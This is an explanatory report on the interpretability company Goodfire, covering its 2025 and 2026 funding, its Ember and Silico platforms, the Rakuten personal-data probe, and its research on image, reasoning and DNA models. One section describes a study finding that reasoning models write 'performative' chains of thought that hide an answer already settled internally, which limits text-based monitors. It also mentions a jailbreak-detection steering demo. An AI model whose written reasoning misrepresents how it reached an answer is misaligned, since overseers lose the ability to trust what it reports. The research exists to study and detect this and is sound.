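# Goodfire's $50 million Series A and its interpretability research plans

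## What did Goodfire announce in April 2025, and what became of its platform?

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of neural networks and sells tools based on that research. Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Ho, the chief executive, had earlier founded a recruiting startup, where Balsam was the founding engineer. McGrath had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Goodfire's first outside money was a $7 million seed round in August 2024, which the company announced in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024). Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a legal form of for-profit company that commits itself to a stated public purpose.

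Goodfire then announced a much larger round, its $50 million Series A, on 17 April 2025 in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures led the round, and the other investors named were Lightspeed Venture Partners, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons.

Anthropic stands out on that list because it builds frontier models (the Claude family) and has its own interpretability researchers. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) called the stake Anthropic's "first direct investment into another company". Anthropic already had an indirect connection to Goodfire, because Menlo had put seed money into the company from a fund that it runs jointly with Anthropic. In a statement that Goodfire published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the investment by saying that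 understanding of AI systems has to keep pace with their abilities, and that mechanistic interpretability is "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. His argument applied to the whole field, and he did not say what Goodfire in particular would do for Anthropic. Goodfire did not say how much of the $50 million came from Anthropic.

### The ideas behind the product

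Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is a hidden unit of the network, with one activation per token.

The simplest way to interpret a neural network is to note what makes each neuron respond, but in early work on image models, researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands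 for a recognisable concept. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now thinks this explanation was wrong for the early image model that did most to persuade the field. But it was the standard view in 2024 and 2025, which is why Goodfire built its product around features rather than neurons.

The tool for finding features was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Write $h$ for the list of activations at one token, $d_i$ for the direction in activation space that belongs to feature $i$, and $z_i \ge 0$ for how strongly that feature is present. Training looks for directions and strengths that make this quantity small, on average, over a great many tokens:

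$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of } z_i \text{ that are not zero})$$

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding $h$. The right-hand term is a charge of $\lambda$ for every feature used. (A plain count is awkward to optimise, so in practice researchers penalise the sum of the $z_i$ instead, or keep only the largest few and set the rest to zero.)

Suppose, as a toy example, that a network has two neurons and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For one token the activations are (3.1, 4). The SAE could rebuild them exactly with two features, as 3.1 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). Or it could use (0.6, 0.8) alone, at strength 5.06, which gives (3.036, 4.048) and a squared error of 0.0064. With $\lambda = 1$, the exact version has a loss of 2 and the approximate one has a loss of 1.0064, so the SAE uses the single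 feature. If that third direction stands for, say, legal language, a reader who looked only at the two neurons would have seen both of them active and missed the concept. The drawback is that the method discards some of the original signal.

A dictionary has two main uses, probing and steering. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations or from the SAE's feature strengths. Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, most simply by adding a multiple of one feature's direction. In the toy case, adding 2 times (0.6, 0.8) would push the model further towards legal language.

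### Four commitments and no timetable

Goodfire named four uses for the money:

1. to expand its research;
2. to develop Ember, its interpretability platform, in partnership with customers;
3. to run "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers";
4. to release further research previews on image processing, advanced reasoning language models and scientific modelling.

The company set no dates for these commitments, did not say how it would divide the $50 million among them, and listed no research problems it meant to solve. The only partner quoted in the announcement was Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation whose DNA model, Evo 2, Goodfire had already helped to interpret. Most of the commitments are so broad that it would be hard to fail at them outright, since any new paper expands research. Ember is the exception, because outsiders can check whether the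 platform exists and has users.

Ho's July 2025 essay for Goodfire, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, left the full research agenda to "another post" but named four areas in which the field needs breakthroughs. The first is representational geometry, the shapes that related features form together inside a network. The second is attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one token to another. The third is linking representations to computations, because knowing which concepts a network represents does not explain what the network does with them. The fourth is scaling up the discovery of circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out an algorithm.

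Ho acknowledges that these are large open questions. In the essay, Ho puts the number of full-time interpretability researchers in the world at fewer than 150, calls the timeline uncertain, and concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained. Ho is optimistic mostly because a researcher with a model's weights can record every activation and repeat any experiment as often as the computing budget allows, whereas a biologist has to work with imperfect measurements of a cell.

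### What Ember let people do

Goodfire had launched Ember in December 2024, before the Series A closed, as a hosted service that programmers could call from their own code. It supported two open-weight language models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire trained the SAEs and ran the models on its own machines, while customers worked with the features.

A user could look up which features were active as the model processed a text, then turn some of them up or down. Choosing the right features and strengths is difficult in a model with 70 billion parameters, so Goodfire added an Auto Steer mode that proposed settings from a short written request. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gave the example of an engineer who asks for puns in every answer. Steering could also be conditional. In one Goodfire demonstration, Ember turned up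 the model's refusal feature when it detected the pattern of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

Users could also build classifiers. In Goodfire's example, a decision tree judged the sentiment of financial text from just three features, which the company's researchers had labelled "partial ownership stakes," "gradual improvement," and "business expansion." It was right 75% of the time. Goodfire gave no other method's score for comparison, so the result shows little more than that the approach is possible.

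Users soon found steering hard to control. Turning a feature up a little did nothing, turning it up a lot made the model produce gibberish, and only a narrow range in between worked. Balsam, now the chief technology officer, explained why in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Ember pushed activations along straight lines, but many concepts lie on curves. The days of the week, for example, form something like a ring, and a straight push from Monday towards Friday cuts through the middle, which doesn't correspond to any day. The model then has to continue from a state unlike any it normally produces.

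In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the launch post, saying that Ember had grown into a general-purpose platform for many kinds of AI model and that the Llama service was one early application. From then on "Ember" meant both a specific service that anyone could sign up for and Goodfire's tooling in general, which makes its later history harder to follow.

### The Rakuten deployment

The best-documented commercial use of this tooling is at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company. Rakuten wanted to detect personal information (names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses) in the messages people send to its AI agents and filter it out before any further processing. In October 2025, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff of both companies, described the method and results.

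The system runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one. As the small model reads a message, the system passes activations from one of its middle layers through an SAE with 32,768 features. A probe then decides whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data, without asking the small model a question or having it write an answer. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train the probe on real customers' messages. It used synthetic messages instead, without knowing whether the probe would work on real ones in both English and Japanese.

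When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, it reached an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% when they read the same model's activations with the SAE probe. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items that get flagged.) Prompting alone reached comparable accuracy only with much bigger models, and the probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a marketing account of the same project, gives the range as 15 to 500 times and adds that the two teams did the work on Ember.

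The SAE accounts for less of this success than the headline suggests. The cost saving comes from probing a small model, and Goodfire noted that an ordinary probe on raw activations would save just as much. The researchers also tested a conventional alternative, a considerably smaller language model called DeBERTa that they had trained further on the same task. It did as well as the SAE probe when a detection had to mark the exact boundaries of a name or address, and better when marking half of it was enough. Goodfire wrote that customers should prefer the conventional method for some purposes. It argued that probes are convenient because a company that already runs the small model can add another probe for a new kind of data at almost no cost, without disturbing the existing ones.

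The SAE did make the probes more robust, as SAE probes lost much less of their accuracy than ordinary probes in the move from synthetic messages to real ones. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies, including one from Google DeepMind, had mostly found that SAE features gave probes no advantage. Goodfire suggested several reasons for the difference, including the large gap between synthetic and real data, the Japanese text, and an SAE with a smaller dictionary than usual. The advantage disappeared on English-only text. The Rakuten deployment therefore showed a measured benefit, but on a task that suited SAEs unusually well.

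### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire raised its next round in February 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, with B Capital in the lead. Menlo and Lightspeed invested again. Anthropic was not among the investors named, though the list ended with "and others". (The price has apparently kept climbing: in November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported on talks between OpenAI and Goodfire.)

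The February announcement does not use the name Ember. Goodfire now described its platform as a "model design environment", which its researchers used and shared with customers, for drawing insights from models and data, improving a model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. Its two purposes were scientific discovery and what Goodfire calls intentional design, which means using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns. Any programmer had been able to sign up for Ember, but Goodfire now said that it worked "deeply and selectively" and was taking on a few design partners.

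The largest model on Ember at its launch had 70 billion parameters, but by 2026 frontier models had passed a trillion. Training an SAE for a model that big requires activations from billions of tokens, and a naive setup processing 100 tokens per second would take about a year to get through three billion. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, also from February 2026, explains how its engineers collected that many overnight for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters. They modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models efficiently, to copy out the activations of one layer without holding up the model. A machine with eight graphics processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines finished in six hours. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes.

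Goodfire then trained an SAE on these activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The post describes the engineering thoroughly but doesn't explain how the steering works. Still, the work shows that interpretability methods can run on more than toy models, which people often doubt. Anthropic's early SAE work, published in 2023, used a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In the 2026 podcast, Balsam said Goodfire had also repeated some of its newer work on Kimi K3, the successor model.

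Goodfire brought the platform back to market in spring 2026 as Silico. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, published in May, it invited customers to get in touch for access. On the product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire promises that Silico will find out what drives a model's predictions, diagnose faults in its internal representations and correct its behaviour. Ember users picked and adjusted features themselves. The biggest change in Silico is a "model neuroscientist", an AI agent that plans interpretability experiments, runs them and returns the results while the customer supervises.

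By August, Goodfire was selling Silico for $1,000 a month. The Cognitive Revolution describes this as an individual subscription that covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, but the host's introduction to the same episode calls it a price per seat for enterprise customers. The introduction also says Goodfire's custom research projects can easily cost seven figures. According to Verdantix, a research firm, individuals could download Silico for macOS, and companies could install a separate version on their own machines. Balsam said Goodfire was not yet making significant money on the individual plan. His examples of early users include Baseten, which wanted to run models more cheaply, and Prime Intellect, which was automating the later stages of model training. Another user edited a model's weights to rescue a training run that had collapsed into repeating a single opening token.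 These are anecdotes from the seller, and no evidence about Silico yet matches the Rakuten study, with its named baselines and published losses.

Ember is almost certainly no longer offered under that name. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in an independent directory of programming services, stated in mid-2026 that the company was consolidating its Ember work into Silico, and the podcast's notes refer to the "old Ember demo". Goodfire seems to have kept the technology but dropped the open sign-up service for Llama models.

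Silico's status was less clear by the end of the year. In September, the website menu above Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) still listed Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, and a link to prices. In November, the menu above *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) listed only "LLMs" and "Life Sciences", and an invitation to talk to the team. The shorter menu is weak evidence that Goodfire has dropped Silico, and the company may well be selling it under those two headings. But the change would fit a move back towards a small number of large customers.

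## What came of the promised work on image, reasoning and scientific models?

Goodfire had already published work in two of the three fields where it promised research previews. *Interpreting Evo 2*, about a DNA model, appeared on 20 February 2025. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* followed on 15 April, two days before the funding announcement, according to Goodfire's list of research. These earlier releases don't count towards the promise, but Goodfire has since released new work in all three fields.

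### Images

Goodfire released the image preview first, on 27 May 2025. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced Paint With Ember, a web tool for making pictures by editing an image generator's activations instead of describing the picture in words. The tool used Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, which needs only one to four steps per image and so can redraw the picture almost as fast as the user paints.

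Goodfire worked on the layer where the model sets the overall composition. At that layer the image is a grid of 16 × 16 patches, each with its own list of activations. Goodfire trained an SAE with 10,240 features on these lists, but the features were too fine to paint with. Hundreds were active in a single image, and no one feature stood for a whole cat's head. Goodfire therefore grouped them into larger units called factors, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. Write $X$ for the table of feature strengths in one image, with 256 rows (one per patch) and 10,240 columns (one per feature). The technique looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $X$:

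$$X \approx WH$$

With $N$ factors, $W$ has 256 rows and $N$ columns, and its entries are the strength of each factor in each patch. $H$ has $N$ rows and 10,240 columns, and each row is the blend of features that makes up one factor. Three to eight factors usually gave the most intuitive results. The tool computes new factors for each image from the same set of features.

In one of Goodfire's examples, a language model labelled the three factors "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". Suppose a user drags the horse four patches to the left. The horse's column of $W$ holds 256 numbers, one for each patch in the grid, and the tool shifts them four patches to the left. A patch where the horse had strength 5 might now have strength 0, and the user can paint grass into the gap. Multiplying the new $W$ by the old $H$ gives new feature strengths for every patch. The SAE converts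 these into activations, which the generator uses to finish the picture. To erase the horse, the user would set its numbers to zero. To change what the horse looks like, the user would instead edit its row of $H$, which is how Goodfire made a sailboat look more like a ship with large sails.

Some features adapted to the surrounding image, unlike a simple cut and paste. One represented hands held to the face in distress. When Goodfire painted it onto a monkey, the monkey raised its own paws instead of gaining human hands. Written prompts and painted activations sometimes conflicted, so the public version accepts prompts only for style. Goodfire illustrated these results with pictures but did not measure how often an edit did what the user wanted. Its research list up to June 2026 includes no later preview of an image generator.

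### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Safety researchers hope to catch bad intentions or faulty logic by reading that text, which only works if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from Goodfire and Harvard, tested whether it does in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The paper calls a chain of thought performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

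The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly rewards recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways. They used a probe to read it from the activations. They made the model answer immediately, which they call forced answering. They also gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the first model would choose. This last method, the monitor, uses only the text a human reader would see.

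An ordinary probe, which uses one token at a time, predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers correctly only 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers switched to an attention probe, which classifies a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far and learns in training which tokens to weight most. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, so the attention probe was probably reading an answer already present in the activations rather than computing one itself.

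On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were both highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. The researchers compared how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the text. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer at about the same rate as the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

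One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model wrote any reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. On a question about the programming language Python, however, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

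The Python case is a reason not to treat an early reading as a final decision, since a model can favour an answer and still use the text to check it. The monitor was also instructed to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, which probably widens the gap at the start. But forced answering supports the main result without relying on a trained probe, because the model could usually give its final MMLU answer when interrupted early.

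Probe accuracy also depended on model size. On smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the best probe's average accuracy on MMLU was 55% at 1.5 billion parameters and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for the full model. Larger models seem to reach their answers earlier on the same questions, so a reader may learn less from the early part of their reasoning.

The abstract overstates one finding when it says that moments of backtracking or sudden insight occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, the monitor found 0.020 such moments per step when the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 0.045 in the rest. They were therefore about half as common in the confident responses, not nearly absent. The researchers also found that neither shifts in the probe's reading nor changes of course in the text consistently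 came first. The results varied with the model and with how many steps ahead the researchers looked.

In practice, the probe can be used to stop the model once the probe is confident enough of the answer. With a 95% confidence threshold on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used half as many tokens. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, without stating the thresholds. This is the most thorough of the previews Goodfire promised, though four-option questions make an early answer unusually easy to detect.

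### Evo 2 and the tree of life

The science work started with Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Before the Series A, Goodfire had trained an SAE on layer 26 of 32 in the model's 7-billion-parameter version. Goodfire found features that matched known biology, including stretches of DNA that code for proteins, the helices and sheets that proteins fold into, and viral sequences embedded in bacterial genomes (prophages). The training data had no labels for these. Steering the model to design new proteins showed only "early signs of life".

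Arc has since had more success at design without steering features. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), published when the model's paper came out in *Nature*, reported that 16 of 285 virus designs worked in the laboratory. Arc produced the designs by training Evo 2 further on similar viruses.

*LAMBDA*, an independent study by Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature picked them out clearly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature does detect prophages, and surprisingly well given that no one trained it to, but the best conventional tool would serve a biologist better.

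Goodfire's first Evo 2 release after the funding round was *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, in August 2025. It tested whether the model places closely related species near each other. Goodfire ran 4,000-letter stretches from the genomes of over 2,400 bacterial species through the model and averaged the activations into one point per species. It then compared the distances between points with distances on the accepted evolutionary tree. Since the points seemed to lie on a curved surface, Goodfire linked each species to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through these links. The path lengths had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance. Goodfire also trained a flat projection of the activations to match the tree, and it reached a correlation of 0.98 on branches left out of training.

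A small team on ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, tried to repeat this in four and a half days with one graphics processor. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.379 for the paths and 0.504 for the projection. The team still saw the same general pattern. They suspect that most of the shortfall comes from their choice of species, because Goodfire had not specified which ones it used. But they measured the projection on the same species they had trained it on, which is normally an easier test than Goodfire's.

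Even a perfect correlation would not show that the model represents ancestry. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the four DNA letters and similar short sequences, and averaging over many stretches of a genome preserves those similarities. A model that tracked only those features would also place relatives close together.

### The Alzheimer's biomarkers

Goodfire's boldest scientific result, published in January 2026, concerned Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the AI neuroscience company Prima Mente. Prima Mente had trained it on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help to control which genes are active. Pleiades can be used on cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that the model detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89% success rate, or 97%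 in combination with protein markers. Goodfire explained in a customer story that Prima Mente still had to find out which signals the model was using so that it could validate specific biomarkers in experiments and move towards regulatory approval.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company investigated which signals an Alzheimer's classifier relied on. Probes showed that the model's last layer accurately encoded both the methylation and the length of a fragment, but not which of the two the classifier used. Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

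They then tested the idea without the neural network. They took seven measures of fragment length, such as the mean and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They resampled the training group 100 times, kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of those rounds, and fitted a simple logistic regression to them. The training group had 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and the test group had 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

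The table compares the results on those 25 people with the results of classifiers that Goodfire built in the same way from signals already reported in the literature. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
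|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three single signals, but the intervals are very wide and overlap heavily. With 25 people, a few different diagnoses could change the ranking. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which Goodfire took as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. The classifier could also have scored this way because it failed to generalize to a third dataset.

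On its *Life Sciences* product page, Goodfire calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The method has a good claim to the credit, because Goodfire started from the model's internals, got an answer it did not expect, and turned it into a classifier that anyone can inspect.

But the signal was already known in medicine. Cristiano and colleagues published on DNA fragmentation in the blood of cancer patients in *Nature* in 2019, and Goodfire cites that paper. The new step was applying fragment length to Alzheimer's, which Goodfire, citing two reviews, says nobody had explored systematically. A researcher who knew the cancer work could have thought of trying it without analyzing a neural network, although the analysis gave a reason to try it before other signals.

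The claim to be "first" is also debatable, because it depends on which findings count as major. In May 2026, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* listed the Alzheimer's work alongside a 2025 paper by Simon and Zou on protein models as examples of extracting scientific knowledge from foundation models.

The word "major" is the hardest to defend. Goodfire called the work an early proof of concept and warned that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. In January it said that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but the May article repeated the finding without citing new data or outside confirmation. Without such confirmation, the finding is a promising hypothesis about Alzheimer's, and the product page's claim is premature.

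### Genetic variants and materials

The largest scientific release came in April 2026, from a collaboration with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million human genetic variants, and for roughly half of them nobody knows whether they are harmful. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* used Evo 2 to predict which variants cause disease and what they disrupt. Evo 2's training data included no human genetic variation.

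For each variant, the researchers ran the normal and the altered DNA through Evo 2 and trained a probe on the difference between the activations. Activations over a long sequence are usually averaged, which discards information about which features occur together. If two features each appear once in a sequence of two positions, their averages are both 0.5, whether they appear at the same position or at different ones. But the average of their product is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Goodfire's probe used this pairwise information (the covariance), so it could detect, for example, a short DNA pattern that matters only inside a particular structure.

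The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants that change a single DNA letter. (*EVEE*, the preprint on the same work, gives the number of variants as 833,000.) It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which Goodfire had not trained it on. It outperformed protein models, earlier methods using genome models, and older scores that combine many sources of evidence. Protein models such as AlphaMissense cover only variants that swap one building block of a protein for another. The probe's high overall score partly reflects easy cases, since variants that cut a protein short are usually harmful and those that leave it unchanged are usually harmless.

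To explain its predictions, Goodfire trained further probes to recognise known biological elements, such as the sites where cells cut and join RNA, and measured how much each variant changed their readings. A language model then wrote an explanation from these changes and information about the gene. Another language model scored the explanations for 154 well-documented variants at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2's readings. Because no geneticists judged the explanations, the scores are weak evidence that a doctor could rely on them. Goodfire also acknowledged that the probes can detect only mechanisms that biologists already know. The predictions are free to use online, which makes this the easiest of Goodfire's scientific results for outsiders to check.

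Goodfire also announced a materials science partnership with Radical AI in July 2025 and published *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* on 1 April 2026. It is the only materials paper on the company's research list up to June 2026, which also includes four biology releases.

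## Which parts of a neural network does Goodfire now think can be understood?

When Goodfire announced its Series A, it presented SAEs as one of its team's leading achievements. Its researchers have since proposed three other ways to divide a network into pieces that people can understand. One group splits up the weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns in training. Another looks for curved shapes in the activations, and a third has gone back to studying individual neurons. All three groups think a single SAE feature is usually the wrong thing to study, though for different reasons.

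### Splitting up the weights

An SAE describes a network's activations, but not how its parameters compute them. Parameter decomposition is meant to describe that computation directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) sets out the version that Goodfire's later work builds on. Bushnaq and Braun did most of their share of the paper's work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

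The weights of one layer form a matrix $W$, which turns incoming activations into outgoing ones. The method writes it as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part is "rank-one", meaning it reads the incoming activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes to the output along one direction, $u_c$. The parts can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, in case the network uses superposition.

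For each input $x$, small helper networks give every part a score $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the network needs the part for this input, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. To test the scores, the researchers multiply each part by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A part with a score of 1 therefore stays whole, while a part with a score of 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Write $W'$ for the weights after this masking, $f$ for the network's output, and $D$ for a measure of the difference between two outputs. Leaving out an extra term that masks one layer at a time, training minimises:

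$$\Big\lVert W-\sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\rVert^2+\beta_1\, D\big(f(x\,|\,W'),\,f(x\,|\,W)\big)+\beta_2\sum_c g_c(x)^p$$

The parts must add up to the original weights, masking the unneeded parts must not change the output, and each part counted as needed adds a penalty.

As a toy example, take a layer with two inputs and two ways to split its weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5\\-1&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

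For the input (1, 0), the layer outputs (2, 0). In the first split, the part containing the 3 contributes nothing to this output, so it can be masked without effect and only one part is needed. In the second split, the parts contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1), and halving the second contribution changes the output to (1.5, 0.5). Both parts are needed, which doubles the penalty. Training therefore favors the first split, which reflects how the layer handles its two inputs separately.

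The researchers tested the method on small networks whose workings they already knew. One of these networks represented five features in only two dimensions. The method could use up to 20 parts but used five, each matching the weights for one feature.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a language model. Random masks seldom hit on the most damaging combination of removals, so the researchers added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the masks that change the output most. Write $D(m)$ for the change in output under masks $m$, $g_{c,t}$ for the score of part $c$ at token $t$, $N$ for the number of tokens, and $\Delta$ for whatever remains of the original weights after subtracting all the parts. The new loss is:

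$$\beta_1\max_m D(m)+\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_m D(m)+\frac1N\sum_{c,t}g_{c,t}^{\,p}\Big[\beta_3+\beta_4\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{t'}g_{c,t'}^{\,p}\Big)\Big]+\beta_5\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The logarithm makes training less likely to merge unrelated jobs into one part. Before weighting and averaging, one part needed for six tokens has a penalty of 6 × log₂7, or about 16.8. Two parts, each needed for three tokens, have a total penalty of 12.

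The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 parts available, about 10,000 stayed in use, and processing a token required 205 on average. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available eightfold. By contrast, the features in transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, kept splitting into finer ones as the dictionaries grew.

The table gives the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, under different masks. The last column shows how much of the original training it would take to reach the same loss.

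| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without masks | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts scoring above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the selected parts makes the model much worse, equivalent to one that has completed 8% of its training. SAEs also make models worse. The researchers cite an earlier result in which replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features left a model equivalent to one that had completed 10% of its training.

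One case study traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. One chain of parts carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and removing the last part in this chain makes "his" the top prediction. Another chain detects the verb and favours a pronoun. Six parts were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, so the six parts don't fully explain the prediction. A set that withstood the adversary better needed 150 parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the whole set.

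They also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of one part so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, and the researchers admit that they picked a favourable task.

The decomposition is still fragile. The adversary could shift the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence) after 20 steps of searching, and by 40 after 320 steps. Scale is also an obstacle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, reports that these methods reach models of about 100 million parameters and treats their scalability as an open question. Kimi K2 Thinking, on which Goodfire has trained an SAE, is about 15,000 times larger than the model in this study.

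### Concepts that lie on curves

Goodfire's geometry research, most of it from spring 2026, is based on a different criticism of SAEs. An SAE feature is a straight direction, so it can only represent how strongly a concept is present. But temperature varies smoothly, and the days of the week run in a cycle. If a network gives similar activations to similar values, those activations will form a curve or a surface, which researchers call a manifold.

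In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes for days, ages, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shapes affect what the model does. The researchers call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope", since real activations may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

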